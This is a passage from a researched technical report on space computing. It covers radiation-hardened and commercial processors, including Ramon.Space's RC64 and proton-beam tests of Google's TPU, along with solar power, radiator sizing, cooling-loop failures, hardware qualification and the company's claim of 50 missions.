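Codes and voting can't stop a latch-up, so the board needs a sensor that detects a sudden rise in current and cuts the power before the chip overheats. Detection is easier with a chip that draws a steady 8 watts than with an AI accelerator whose consumption swings by hundreds of watts as its workload changes, because the swings could mask the extra current from a small latch-up.

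Frozen processors need a watchdog, a separate timer that restarts them when their regular signal stops. Saving progress also helps, as it does with interruptions from heat. Li and colleagues recommend combining all these measures and having operators run sanity checks on the outputs, since a computer can produce wrong results without freezing.

Finally, engineers put the hardware in a particle beam and count the failures. The count gives a "cross-section", the size of the target that the chip effectively presents to the particles:

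cross-section = errors ÷ particles per square centimeter

Multiplying the cross-section by the number of particles expected in orbit each year gives a yearly error rate. A beam can deliver years of radiation in minutes, but only from one type of particle. A complete test also needs heavy ions, because protons mostly upset a chip indirectly, by striking nuclei in the silicon, and a chip that survives a proton beam may still latch up when a heavy cosmic ray hits it.

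### The RC64

Ramon.Space's best-documented processor is the RC64, which Ran Ginosar and others presented at several ESA events. It has 64 signal-processing cores that run at 300 MHz, according to Ginosar's 2016 slides, *RC64 65nm Rad-Hard Hi-Rel Manycore High-Performance DSP for Software Defined Payloads*. A hardware scheduler assigns small tasks to the cores, which exchange data only through a shared 4-megabyte memory. The chip runs no operating system, so there is less software for a stray particle to crash. The slides list power consumption as 8 watts for the cores and 2 watts for the high-speed data links.

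The first chips arrived in August 2017. In *RC64*, Ginosar and Israeli gave the chips' speed as 25 GFLOPS, or 25 billion floating-point operations per second, using 32-bit numbers. A year earlier, the planned speed was 40 GFLOPS.

The company wanted the chip to withstand every kind of damage described above by surviving at least 300 krad, resisting latch-up, protecting its memory against flipped bits and recovering by itself from functional interrupts. At Google's estimate of 150 rad a year, the chip would take 2,000 years to accumulate 300 krad. That margin is of almost no use in low Earth orbit, though it would matter on a long mission through the radiation belts or near Jupiter. A satellite at 500 km would benefit mainly from the resistance to latch-up and the automatic recovery.

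Ginosar, Aviely and colleagues (2019) reported in *RC64-Based NOGAH Systems Enabling Software Defined Satellite Payloads* that the chip was free of latch-up, recovered from all interrupts and was "available now", though only "almost fully tested". The slides give no beam conditions or error rates to support these claims. According to Ginosar and Israeli, buyers had agreed to skip the fullest level of military and European space screening because the chip would process signals and not control the spacecraft. This is a sensible saving, but it limits what the chip is suitable for.

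By 2022 the RC64 had a different role. *RC64 Space Manycore enabled by SpaceWire & SpaceFibre* (Ginosar, 2022) describes it as an "infrastructure" chip that moves data around a planned data center in space, while general-purpose processors and AI accelerators do the heavy computing. Ginosar compared it with the chips that handle networking and storage in data centers on Earth so that the main processors don't have to. The network would run at less than 30 percent of capacity, leaving room to route traffic around a failed part. The change made sense because the RC64, made on a 65-nanometer process, could no longer compete on speed but could still supervise faster, more fragile parts.

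### NuStream and the current products

Ramon.Space now sells complete units under three main names. NuStream stores data. NuPod combines NuStream with an AI signal processor, according to satsearch's marketplace listing, *NuPod*. It also includes a radio, according to Payload's *Complete Remote Sensing Solution*, an article Ramon.Space sponsored. NuComm handles communications traffic. The UK Space Agency funded work on the next generation of NuComm in 2024, as Oxford (2024) reported in *Ramon.Space to develop next-gen digital onboard communication processors for UK constellations*.

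None of these descriptions identifies the processor. Ramon.Space's product page, *Resilient Space Computing Systems*, advertises an in-house "manycore" chip, which could equally be the RC64 or a successor. The 2022 slides mention a next generation with faster links. SatNow's *Ramon.Space Expands Radiation-Tolerant Space Computing Systems for Satellite Missions* calls the current systems radiation-tolerant, a lower standard than the radiation-hardened RC64 meets, though trade writers don't always use the two terms strictly.

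The public record is clearer about how NuStream handles radiation. Ramon.Space's (2022) announcement attributed the product's radiation tolerance to a "Virtual Radiation Shield" that the RC64 controls, and it mentions no physical shield. According to the product page, the technology corrects errors in external memories and data links, monitors the system's health and enforces recovery. The page also mentions RAID, a standard way of spreading data over several drives so that the system can rebuild the contents of one that fails.

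NuStream most likely uses commercial flash memory, which is dense and cheap, supervised by a hardened processor, the RC64. The RC64 would check data as it is read from the flash, repair flipped bits, and restart any memory chip that froze. Ginosar and Israeli described RC64 systems this way, with hardened processors surrounded by "enhanced" commercial memories. This arrangement is sound because the flash can fail in several ways without data loss as long as the RC64 keeps working.

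Tests on ordinary drives suggest what faults such a controller must handle. *Learning in Orbit* (2026) reports that in 2022 the Aerospace Corporation, an American research organization, put four commercial solid-state drives in a proton beam. The two Western Digital drives froze a tenth as often as the two from other makers, one of which, a Greenliant, failed permanently. At an altitude of about 500 km, each Western Digital drive would be expected to freeze about once every two years and need its power turned off and on. A recorder with 20 such drives would have about ten freezes a year, which is manageable if recovery is automatic.

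Ramon.Space's announcement of NuStream gives no capacity, recording speed or error rate. Without the capacity, a satellite operator can't tell whether a unit could hold the 11 terabytes that the imaging satellite in the downlink example leaves on board each day.

### Testing the "Earth-grade" claim

In November 2026, Shabtai said the company had proved that "Earth-grade computing works in space", and The Jerusalem Post reported that, according to the company, its products can match the speed and power of servers on Earth. The table compares the RC64, the only Ramon.Space processor with detailed public figures, with two Nvidia accelerators. The H100 dates from 2022 and has flown in orbit, and the B200 is newer and widely used. Nvidia's figures are peak rates for the versions with the highest power limits.

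| | RC64 | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit operations per second | 25 billion | 67 trillion | About 75 trillion |
| 16-bit operations per second | 100 billion | About 990 trillion | About 2,250 trillion |
| Power | 8 W (cores only) | 700 W | 1,000 W |
| 32-bit operations per second per watt | 3.1 billion | 96 billion | 75 billion |
| 16-bit operations per second per watt | 12.5 billion | 1.4 trillion | 2.25 trillion |

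In the RC64's 16-bit figure, each of its 50 billion multiply-and-add steps counts as two operations. These operations are integer, while Nvidia's are floating-point, so the comparison in that row is approximate.

In 32-bit arithmetic, the H100 is about 2,700 times faster than the RC64 and 31 times more efficient. The cores of enough RC64 chips to match it would draw some 21 kilowatts. In 16-bit arithmetic, which AI models use far more, the B200 is over 20,000 times faster than the RC64 and 180 times more efficient. In the company's own filtering test, Ginosar and colleagues measured 16 billion 16-bit operations per second per watt, only slightly better than the table's figure.

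So the claim is false for the RC64 if "servers" means AI servers. An ordinary server without an accelerator is an easier standard to meet, but its main processor still performs trillions of 32-bit operations a second. The claim could be true of a current product that contains modern commercial processors controlled by an RC64 or its successor, as in the 2022 plan. To check that, a customer would need the name of the main processor, its measured speed and power, the radiation dose the unit can tolerate, and its error rate in a radiation beam. Ramon.Space's product page lists none of these. Until the company publishes them, "Earth-grade" is best read as meaning that engineers can write and update the software much as they would on the ground.

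### Commercial AI chips in a proton beam

Google took the opposite approach and tested an unmodified data center chip. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put a Trillium TPU, one of Google's AI accelerators, and its host server in a 67 MeV proton beam at the University of California, Davis. The beam covered the chip and its stacked memory while the researchers ran memory tests, calculations and a complete AI model.

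The total dose was a minor problem. The memory began to show irregularities at 2 krad, almost three times the five-year requirement of 750 rad. Everything else, including the AI model, kept working up to 15 krad, the highest dose tested, which equals the dose from a century in the planned orbit. Only one chip was tested to that level, so the result provides little evidence of how much chips vary.

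Single-event effects were more frequent. The table shows the average time between failures in orbit, calculated from Google's results, for one chip or host running continuously and receiving 150 rad a year.

| Failure | Dose per failure | Average wait in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Silent wrong result | About 17 rad | 6 weeks |
| Memory error too large to correct | 44 rad | 3.5 months |
| Host crash from its memory | 400 rad | 2.7 years |
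| Host crash from its processor | 450 rad | 3 years |
| TPU crash | 5,000 rad | 33 years |

Crashes are rare enough to be only a nuisance. The two kinds of host crash together occur about once every 17 months, and even an hour's recovery each time would take up less than 0.01% of operating time. Uncorrectable memory errors can at least be detected, so software can discard the result and try again.

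The silent errors matter most because nothing flags them. Google calculated that a chip answering one query per second would give about one wrong result in 3 million. For a chatbot, that is negligible compared with the mistakes the model already makes. During training, though, an error can affect everything the model learns afterward. With 10,000 chips in one training run, a silent error would occur about every six minutes. Google's paper leaves the effect on training to further study.

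The test used only protons, so it doesn't settle the risk of latch-up from heavy cosmic rays. Google calculated the dose of 150 rad a year with standard software, assuming 10 mm of shielding, although *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* describes it as observed. With thinner shielding, the dose would be higher. Engineers also can't safely extend the results to newer chips. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that chips had become less sensitive to single-event effects as transistors shrank, but the trend stops at the 5-nanometer generation. In October 2026, Indiana University and the Belgian research center imec announced a program of radiation tests on advanced chips.

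*Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested an image classifier on a commercial circuit board without error-correcting memory or any other added protection. The program stopped seven times. Two stops needed only a restart of the program, four needed a reboot or reset, and one needed a power cycle. The experiment also showed how a silent error can persist.

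In two other cases the classifier kept running but gave wrong answers. In the longer one, it labeled 39 pictures in a row as birds, although the test set contained no birds. The answers arrived at the normal pace, the system log was clean, and neither a small memory test nor the power readings showed anything unusual. The errors stopped only because the experiment reloaded the chip's configuration on schedule. In a satellite that reloaded once a day, the same fault could have produced wrong answers for up to a day.

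By Google's conversion between dose and particles, Memon and colleagues delivered roughly 36 years' worth of protons during the monitored periods, so nine failures amount to about one every four years. That rate is low for a single small board, but the 39 birds are good evidence against relying on a watchdog alone. An operator can easily catch this kind of fault by inserting a picture with a known answer every few minutes. All nine failures began under the wider of two beams, which also struck the memory chip beside the processor. The memory may therefore be the cause, but the runs also differed in order and dose, so the experiment couldn't confirm it.

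The American company Starcloud launched a commercial chip, Nvidia's H100, in November 2025 and reports using it in December to run a version of Google's Gemini model and train a small language model. A main purpose of the flight was to learn whether such a chip works reliably in space, according to Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU*. Completing those tasks shows that the chip survived launch and worked, but measuring its error rate requires checking months of its answers against known results.

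Google's satellite could test the error rate predicted from beam results. Rojas (2026) reported in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* that it carries four TPUs and has a target life of a year. If the beam results are right, four chips running all year behind the assumed shielding would produce about 35 silent errors. But heat limits the chips to running for 15 minutes at a time. If they ran for a quarter of the year, the expected number would fall to about nine, which would allow only a rough check of the prediction.

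### Which missions suit which parts

Hardened processors are the better choice where the radiation dose is high, the mission is long or a failure would end it. They suit probes to other planets, satellites that spend years in Earth's radiation belts, and the computer that steers any spacecraft. A probe near Jupiter has no replacement, and its operators can't restart it quickly because a signal takes more than half an hour to arrive.

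Commercial chips suit satellites that fly in low orbits, last about five years and do work that tolerates an occasional error, such as sorting images or answering questions with an AI model. The wildfire satellites that run small Nvidia modules are a good example. Commercial chips also suit large fleets, because the operator can send work to another satellite when one fails. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* describes Nvidia's space version of its Vera Rubin platform as meant to be "space-rated". That version may further reduce the difference between commercial and space parts, depending on what radiation level the rating covers.

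An orbital data center that handles data from space probably needs both commercial and radiation-hardened chips. Its AI processors can be commercial, since hardened chips are far slower. The parts that store customers' data, route traffic and restart everything else are worth the cost of hardening, because they are smaller and their failure would affect every customer at once. This is close to the design Ginosar presented in 2022, and it suits Ramon.Space's experience.

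The Virtual Radiation Shield corrects errors in external memory and data links, but Google traced most of its silent errors to the logic and memory inside the accelerator chip, so the shield would not solve that problem. A hardened controller outside the chip would receive the wrong answer intact and pass it on. Ramon.Space's customers would still need to run test questions with known answers or repeat any important calculation.

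## Supplying power and removing heat

A satellite can't use an ordinary data center's cooling system because, as Avi Shabtai told Globes, there is no air in space. On Earth, fans and pumps carry heat from the chips to the atmosphere. In orbit, the heat has to leave as infrared light from a surface called a radiator.

Solar panels turn some of the sunlight that reaches them into electricity. Batteries store part of that electricity for when the satellite is in the dark, and the chips use the rest. Nearly all the electricity the chips use becomes heat, because computing stores almost none of the energy. A computer that draws 1 megawatt (MW), enough to run just under 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, therefore needs panels that supply 1 MW of electricity and radiators that shed 1 MW of heat.

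### Panels and batteries

Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts per square meter. For panels that convert 30 percent of it:

panel area = 1,000,000 W ÷ (1,361 W/m² × 0.30) ≈ 2,450 m²

That is a square about 50 meters on a side. A real satellite needs far more. The base case in *Orbital Data Centers* requires 5,640 square meters for 1 MW of computing. The table shows how its assumptions produce this figure.

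| Assumption added | Panel area |
|---|---|
| Ideal panels, 30 percent efficient | 2,450 m² |
| Overall efficiency of about 22 percent, allowing for gaps between cells, heat and imperfect aim | 3,330 m² |
| 25 percent more power for pumps, radios and other equipment | 4,170 m² |
| 8 percent lost in wiring and converters | 4,530 m² |
| Recharging after short periods of darkness | 4,790 m² |
| 15 percent loss of output as the panels age | 5,640 m² |

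The allowance for aging depends on the type of cell. Forethought cites a Chinese satellite whose expensive space-grade cells lost only about 1.4 percent of their output in eight years. But it expects orbital data centers to use cheap silicon cells, as Starlink does, and assumes that these lose 8 percent a year, which would leave 66 percent of their original power after five years. Using 66 percent in the last row would give an area of about 7,270 square meters.

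In an ordinary orbit at 500 km, a satellite spends up to 36 minutes of each 95-minute circuit in Earth's shadow. To keep a 1 MW computer running, the batteries must deliver 600 kilowatt-hours during each pass through the shadow. Lithium-ion batteries that hold 200 watt-hours per kilogram would weigh 3 tonnes if the satellite could drain them completely, but deep discharges wear them out, and they would go through about 28,000 cycles in five years. If the satellite drains them by only 40 percent, and they lose a fifth of their capacity with age, they must weigh 9.4 tonnes. The solar panels must recharge the batteries while running the chips, so they must produce about 1.7 MW in sunlight.

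Designers can avoid most of this with a dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night. *Revolutionizing Wireless Communications with Space Data Centers* (2026) recommends such orbits because they shorten eclipses and make the power supply steadier. Earth's equatorial bulge turns the orbit by about one degree a day, which keeps it facing the Sun through the year.

The sunlight isn't quite constant, though, because Earth's axis is tilted. For about three months a year, a satellite in this orbit at 500 km passes through Earth's shadow for up to 23 minutes at a time. The base case in *Orbital Data Centers* includes no battery mass, so an operator would have to pause the chips during those eclipses or add about 3 tonnes of batteries.

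A dawn-dusk orbit also has a disadvantage for a data center that serves other satellites, as Ramon.Space's would. Many camera satellites cross the equator in mid-morning, when the light is good for pictures, so the data center would be close to them for only part of each orbit.

### Sizing the radiator

The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the heat that a surface radiates:

P = εσAT⁴

- P is the radiated power in watts.
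- ε is the emissivity, a number from 0 to 1 that compares the surface with a perfect radiator.
- σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power.
- A is the radiating area in square meters.
- T is the temperature in kelvins, which is the Celsius temperature plus 273.

A flat panel radiates from both faces, so each square meter of panel counts twice. At 300 K (27 °C) and an emissivity of 0.9:

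2 × 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 300⁴ ≈ 827 W per square meter of panel

At 300 K (27 °C), shedding 1 MW of heat would take about 1,210 square meters of radiator. At 330 K (57 °C), each square meter sheds about 1,210 watts, so about 830 square meters are enough. Raising the absolute temperature by 10 percent reduces the required area by almost a third. *AsterMind V1* (2026) cites a similar estimate for a smaller computer, in which 4 square meters of two-sided panel shed 4 kilowatts at 45 °C.

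These areas are for a panel that faces only cold, empty space. In orbit, a panel also absorbs direct sunlight, sunlight reflected from Earth, and Earth's own infrared light. Forethought assumes white paint that absorbs 9 percent of sunlight and an Earth that fills a quarter of the panel's view. Under those assumptions, a panel at 300 K that stays edge-on to the Sun absorbs about 60 watts per square meter, which raises the area needed for 1 MW from 1,210 to 1,310 square meters. If the panel faces the Sun, the area rises to 1,560 square meters, or to about 1,960 if the paint also darkens until it absorbs 18 percent of sunlight.

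Forethought's calculation mistakenly applies the 9 percent figure to Earth's infrared light too, although white paint absorbs infrared about as well as it emits it. Correcting this lowers the heat shed at 20 °C from 633 to about 585 watts per square meter. But Forethought also assumes that the radiator always faces the Sun, which a good design would avoid, so its result is still reasonable.

### Why the radiator can't run much hotter

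Heat flows from hot to cold, so the chip has to be warmer than the radiator. *Orbital Data Centers* adds up the temperature drops through the chip's package, into the metal plate that cools it, along the coolant loop and across the radiator panel. According to Forethought, modern AI chips slow down at about 83 to 85 °C, and the coolant usually has to be 15 to 25 degrees cooler than the chip. That limits the coolant to roughly 40 to 60 °C, which makes 330 K (about 57 °C) close to the practical maximum.

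Some published radiator designs are smaller because they run hotter than this. The base case in *Orbital Data Centers* needs 2,500 square meters of radiating surface at 350 K (77 °C). Panels with two exposed faces could be about half that size. Running at 350 K leaves less than 10 degrees for all the temperature drops combined. At 330 K, the same formula gives about 3,430 square meters of radiating surface.

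*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* assumes a higher radiator temperature, 370 K, taken from a social media post by Elon Musk. It calculates that a Starlink satellite producing 40 kilowatts of heat would need 19 square meters of two-sided panel. At 330 K and an emissivity of 0.9, the satellite would need 33 square meters. The paper notes that the radiators visible in pictures of the satellite look two or three times smaller than 19 square meters. The most likely reason is that the satellite produces less heat than the paper assumes.

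Hotter chips also leak more current, so they use more power for the same work, and they wear out sooner. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) weighs these drawbacks against the lighter radiator. A heat pump, which works like a refrigerator, could keep the chips cool while the radiator ran hot, but it would need electricity and therefore more solar panels. Forethought concluded that a heat pump would not be worthwhile.

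### From 10 watts to a megawatt

The table repeats the ideal calculations for three sizes of computer. The batteries are for the ordinary orbit with 36-minute eclipses.

| | 10 W | 1 kW | 1 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Ramon.Space's RC64 processor | One AI accelerator and its supporting parts | A small server farm |
| Solar panels | 245 cm² | 2.45 m² | 2,450 m² |
| Radiator at 300 K | 121 cm² | 1.21 m² | 1,210 m² |
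| Radiator at 330 K | 83 cm² | 0.83 m² | 830 m² |
| Batteries | 94 g | 9.4 kg | 9.4 tonnes |

A 10-watt computer needs a radiator smaller than a postcard, so part of the satellite's outer wall is enough. A 1 kW computer may need a panel that unfolds after launch. A 1 MW computer needs a square radiator 35 meters on a side, which has to fold up inside a rocket, unfold without help and stay pointed away from the Sun.

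The areas grow in proportion to the power, but the difficulty of moving the heat grows faster. An aluminum bar 10 cm long with a cross-section of 10 square centimeters can carry 10 watts with a temperature drop of 6 degrees. Carrying 1 kilowatt through the same bar would require a drop of 600 degrees. A larger computer therefore needs thicker metal or a moving fluid, and much of a larger radiator's surface is farther from the chips.

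The largest cooling system available for comparison is on the International Space Station (ISS). According to NASA's *Active Thermal Control System (ATCS) Overview* (2021), six main radiators, each 23.3 by 3.4 meters, shed 70 kilowatts in total, and four smaller ones shed up to 14 kilowatts each. Together they cover about 645 square meters and shed up to 126 kilowatts. The ideal 1 MW radiator at 300 K (27 °C) would be nearly twice as large and shed eight times as much heat. The station's radiators shed less heat per square meter mainly because they run much colder. The ammonia that cools the station's equipment leaves the pumps at about 3 °C.

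Operators can avoid building one very large radiator by dividing the computing among several satellites. Ten 100-kilowatt satellites would each need about 121 square meters of radiator at 300 K. The total area stays the same, but the heat travels a shorter distance, and losing one satellite removes only a tenth of the computing capacity. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* describes cooling satellites of this size without pumps as plausible.

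Nvidia is aiming to fit its 72-chip orbital system into a third of the mass and volume of the version for Earth, but making the computer smaller does not reduce the size of the radiator. GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026) points out that radiators and power will still limit what the system can do. SpaceX plans to fly it in 2027, according to Udinmwen's *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth* (2026).

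### Short bursts of computing

A small satellite can run a powerful chip for a while without a large radiator by letting its body warm up. Starcloud's H100 satellite weighs 60 kg. If it were all aluminum and shed no heat, running the chip at its full 700 watts would warm the satellite by about 12 degrees in 15 minutes and 47 degrees in an hour.

Brief AI demonstrations in orbit are therefore weak evidence that a satellite can cool the same chip continuously. The 15-minute limit on Google's prototype would be a serious problem for a data center, whose owner wants to sell computing around the clock. It matters less for onboard processing. The imaging satellite in the downlink example records for only a fifth of each orbit, so its computer can work in bursts and cool between them.

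### Moving heat from the chip to the radiator

Conduction through solid metal is the simplest way to carry heat away from a chip, and it has no moving parts. The joints are its weak points because the chip, solder and metal expand and contract by different amounts each time the satellite warms and cools. This can crack the solder or open small gaps that block heat.

A heat pipe carries more heat over a longer distance. It is a sealed tube with a little liquid inside. The liquid evaporates at the hot end, the vapor travels to the cold end and condenses, and a wick draws the liquid back. A leak disables the pipe, but a radiator with many separate pipes loses only a little capacity each time one leaks.

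*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes using flat heat pipes instead of pumps, even in a 16 MW satellite. The chips would be spread across the backs of the solar panels, which also serve as the radiator and run at 20 to 30 °C. At the paper's 370 watts per square meter, 16 MW would take about 43,000 square meters, roughly six soccer fields. The chips would stay cool, but signals between them would have to travel much farther than in a server rack.

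Pumped loops suit large computers with their chips packed closely together. A pump pushes liquid through a cold plate, a metal block with channels that sits against the chip, and then through tubes in the radiator. The amount of liquid depends on how much it may warm up on the way:

flow = heat ÷ (heat capacity of the liquid × temperature rise)

Carrying away 1 MW of heat with water that warms by 10°C takes about 24 kg of water per second. Limiting the rise to 5°C keeps the chips cooler but doubles the flow and more than doubles the pumping power.

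Cooling in orbit therefore uses electricity. One of the station's smaller loops sheds 6 kilowatts of heat on average and has two pump units that draw 275 watts each. If both run, their power draw equals about 9 percent of the heat shed. Forethought puts cooling at 7 to 10 percent of electricity use in Google's and Meta's data centers on Earth. *Revolutionizing Wireless Communications with Space Data Centers* cites 58 percent for data centers on Earth, which would greatly overstate the possible saving for operators like these.

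### How cooling loops fail

Leaks can start with very small defects. In September 2008, photographs of the ISS showed that the skin of one radiator panel had peeled away. *ISS Radiator Face Sheet Anomaly Investigation and Return to Function* (Rodriguez and Morton, 2026) traces the damage to a coolant tube that probably had a flaw too small for the original inspections to find. Gas seeped into the sealed panel until the pressure broke the bonds inside. About 9 grams of nitrogen would have been enough. To catch such a flaw in advance, the builders would have had to test almost 8 km of tubing with helium. A simpler precaution is to put holes in the panel's core so that leaking gas can escape.

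NASA emptied the radiator and didn't use it again until January 2025, when controllers refilled it and raised that loop's capacity by about 40 percent. NASA could wait because the station's designers had given it far more cooling than it needed at first. An orbital data center built as light as possible wouldn't have that margin.

Rodriguez and Morton write that micrometeoroids and debris have hit all the station's radiators but have never caused a leak. That is encouraging, but a much larger radiator could still leak. The six main radiators have 475 square meters of panel and about 18 years of service, or about 8,550 square-meter-years of exposure. Zero leaks over that exposure is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about one leak per 2,850 square-meter-years. At that rate, a 1,210-square-meter radiator would have about two leaks in five years. The station also has metal armor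 around its coolant tubes and flies lower than most planned data centers, at an altitude with less debris.

A large radiator needs valves that can shut off a damaged section. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* also includes spare pumps and replaceable panels. The valves, pumps and panels all make the radiator heavier.

A pump failure can stop the whole computer. An ammonia pump on the International Space Station failed in 2010, and spacewalking astronauts had to replace it, according to the Space.com infographic *International Space Station's Cooling System*. Before the 2025 refill, losing one of the station's two main cooling loops would have forced the crew to turn off up to 80 percent of its payloads, possibly for months. If a data center loses its cooling at full power, chips with a 25-degree margin overheat in about a minute, so the satellite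 has to turn them off automatically.

Still, the station's two main pumps, rated for 13 years, had run for 13 and 20, so five years seems achievable. A data center with no astronauts on board would need a spare pump already connected.

Coolant can also freeze. The surroundings of the station's radiators get as cold as −102.8 °C, according to *Thermal/Vacuum Testing of an International Space Station Active Thermal Control System Radiator* (1996), and stay below ammonia's freezing point of −77.7 °C for 30 minutes per orbit. Rodriguez and Morton think repeated freezing and thawing may have worsened the flaw in the damaged panel.

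*Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) proposes a water loop kept liquid by constant sunlight in a dawn-dusk orbit. Water is easy to handle and gives some protection from radiation, but it expands when it freezes at 0 °C. If a computer shut down during the months with eclipses, the water could freeze and burst the pipes.

### How much the radiator weighs

Estimates of radiator mass differ by a factor of almost 40. The table puts them on the same basis, 1 MW of heat.

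| Radiator | Heat shed per kilogram | Mass for 1 MW |
|---|---|---|
| ISS main radiators | 10 W | 96 tonnes |
| NASA carbon-composite panels, ground tests (Forethought's estimate) | 90 W | 11 tonnes |
| *Orbital Data Centers*, base case | 100 W | 10 tonnes |
| Forethought, conservative | 175 W | 5.7 tonnes |
| Forethought, optimistic | 360 W | 2.8 tonnes |
| *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* | 400 W | 2.5 tonnes |

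*Orbital Data Centers* itself gives 12.5 tonnes, because its 1 MW of computing comes with another 250 kilowatts of heat from other equipment.

Forethought's optimistic radiator sheds about 35 times as much heat per kilogram as the station's. It sheds six times as much heat per square meter, mostly because it runs at 40 °C, and each square meter weighs a sixth as much. The gain from temperature is well-established physics, but the gain from lightness is speculative because nobody has flown such thin panels at this scale, as Forethought acknowledges. The tether design is even lighter, at 5 kg for a panel of 2 by 3 meters. An aluminum sheet of that size and weight would be only 0.3 mm thick, which leaves very little mass for tubes, coolant or protection from debris.

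Assuming the station's heavy construction but an operating temperature of 40 °C gives a cautious estimate of about 16 tonnes per megawatt. For a first large system, 10 to 16 tonnes per megawatt is a more sensible range than Forethought's 3 to 6.

Solar panels add at least as much mass to the satellite as the radiator does, and the operator has to pay to launch both. In the base case of *Orbital Data Centers*, the panels weigh 16.9 tonnes, more than the radiator, and the whole satellite weighs 34 to 59 tonnes. Even if the radiator has to run at 330 K and grows to about 17 tonnes, it weighs about the same as the panels. Tony Pan, a company founder, argues that heat may be the industry's biggest physical obstacle (Pan (2026), in *The hype is real for space-based data centres. So are the challenges*). The most pessimistic estimates that Forethought found have radiators making up 60 percent of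 a satellite's mass, which would be believable if the radiators were like the station's.

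## Testing, flying and producing the computers

Before buying a computer, satellite makers want evidence that a finished unit survives launch and runs in a vacuum, not just that its cooling and error correction should work as designed. Most also want flight heritage. Ramon.Space has much better public evidence for its chips than for its complete computers.

### From prototype to product

Engineers first test a prototype they are willing to ruin. They bolt it to a table that shakes it along three axes, because a rocket's vibration can crack solder and loosen connectors. NASA usually shakes this "qualification" unit about 1.4 times as hard as it expects the launch to. Each unit that will fly then gets a milder "acceptance" test at the expected level, meant to find bad workmanship without wearing the unit out.

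The prototype then goes into a vacuum chamber, where engineers heat and cool it while it runs. Parts that the laboratory air kept cool may now overheat. Trapped gas can also cause damage, and Israel Defense's *‘Israel will become an important hub for Space innovation’*, an interview with Avi Shabtai, gives the example of an air bubble inside a component. Without the atmosphere pressing back, the gas pushes outward with about 10 newtons on every square centimeter, roughly the weight of a 1 kg mass, which is enough to lift a badly glued part.

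A chamber test usually includes only a few hot and cold cycles, over a wider temperature range than the satellite should encounter in orbit. A satellite in low Earth orbit circles the planet about 5,500 times a year. The test is therefore good at finding weak joints but much worse at predicting wear.

Radiation tests use sample parts, because the dose damages them. A slide deck from Cobham Gaisler (2021), a Swedish maker of space processors, gives the test schedule for one small control chip, the GR716A. The prototype passed its functional test in December 2018, its performance test in April 2019 and its radiation test that September. Flight qualification was still under way in 2021, with a target of the third quarter. Meeting that target would mean the process took about two and three-quarter years from the first working prototype, with most of that time coming after the radiation test.

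A later table from Gaisler lists flight versions of the GR716A as available. It cites one European standard for qualification, which checks the design and production process on samples, and another for screening, which checks individual parts. Nexithon Technologies says qualification cycles for space memory last a decade. Gaisler's timetable suggests that an experienced supplier can complete qualification much faster.

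The last step in testing is a flight. Space agencies rate technology on a nine-level readiness scale, and only hardware that has worked on a real mission reaches the top level. The rating applies to the version that flew, so a new memory chip or a redesigned board weakens it. Ramon.Space (2024) reports that it obtained certification to AS9100, an aerospace quality standard, in December 2022. The certificate covers how a company controls and documents its work, but it doesn't show that any product works in orbit.

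### What volume production leaves out

If a vacuum chamber held ten computers and a test took a week, one chamber could test about 520 units a year. It could test an order of 70 in seven weeks, but a factory making 10,000 a year would need about 20 chambers and staff to run them. The chips are less of an obstacle because, according to Ramon.Space's product page, they are made in standard high-volume processes.

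A volume manufacturer therefore tends to give the full vacuum test to a few units from each batch and a short electrical and temperature test to the rest. It may also buy commercial parts without screening each one. But small samples are weak evidence. If five units from a large batch all pass, up to 45 percent of the batch could still be defective at the usual 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a defect rate above 5 percent takes 59 passes in a row. Engineers learn more from a small sample by testing it well beyond the expected conditions, which shows how much margin each unit has.

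NASA accepts this trade in its guide to small satellites, because low cost makes more risk tolerable and a fleet of cheap satellites can match one expensive spacecraft. The reasoning holds if the failures are unrelated. If 5 percent of a 70-satellite fleet fails, the operator loses three or four satellites and can launch spares. But if all 70 use the same computer model, a bad batch of capacitors could disable the whole fleet. This is the main risk that skipping tests adds, and spares with the same computer don't reduce it. Launching a few units early and mixing parts from several batches both help. New software can work around some faults after launch, but it can't work around a cracked joint.

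Fortune (2021) reported that an off-the-shelf computer from Hewlett Packard Enterprise ran on the International Space Station for 658 days instead of the planned year. But it sat inside the cabin, with air around it and astronauts nearby, so its record doesn't show how the same machine would do on the outside of a satellite.

### Counting the missions

Ramon.Space's claim of more than 50 missions without a failure dates back to at least February 2021, when Shabtai used the number in an interview with Ovadia (2021) for *Israeli spacetech company is delivering products that are literally out of this world*. Company releases repeated it in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and Payload put the figure at about 50 in March 2026. If the company's products had been flying steadily, it would have had to update the number.

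The claim also predates the current products. SatNews' *High-Capacity Space-Resilient Storage Solution Debuts from Ramon.Space* (2022) dates the debut of the NuStream data recorder to March 2022, thirteen months after Shabtai's interview. So most of the 50 missions must have come from something else. Ginosar identified it in his 2022 slides as the GR712RC, the only product he listed under "heritage."

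The GR712RC is a dual-core processor that Ramon.Space doesn't sell under its own name. According to the *GR712RC* product page from Frontgrade Gaisler, a Swedish company formerly called Cobham Gaisler, the Israeli manufacturer Tower makes the chip using Ramon's RadSafe technology. RadSafe is a library of small radiation-resistant circuits that engineers assemble into larger chips. Cobham Gaisler's *GR740 and GR716 (and GR712RC) Development Status and Applications* (2017) counted 50 "project wins" for the processor as of January 2017.

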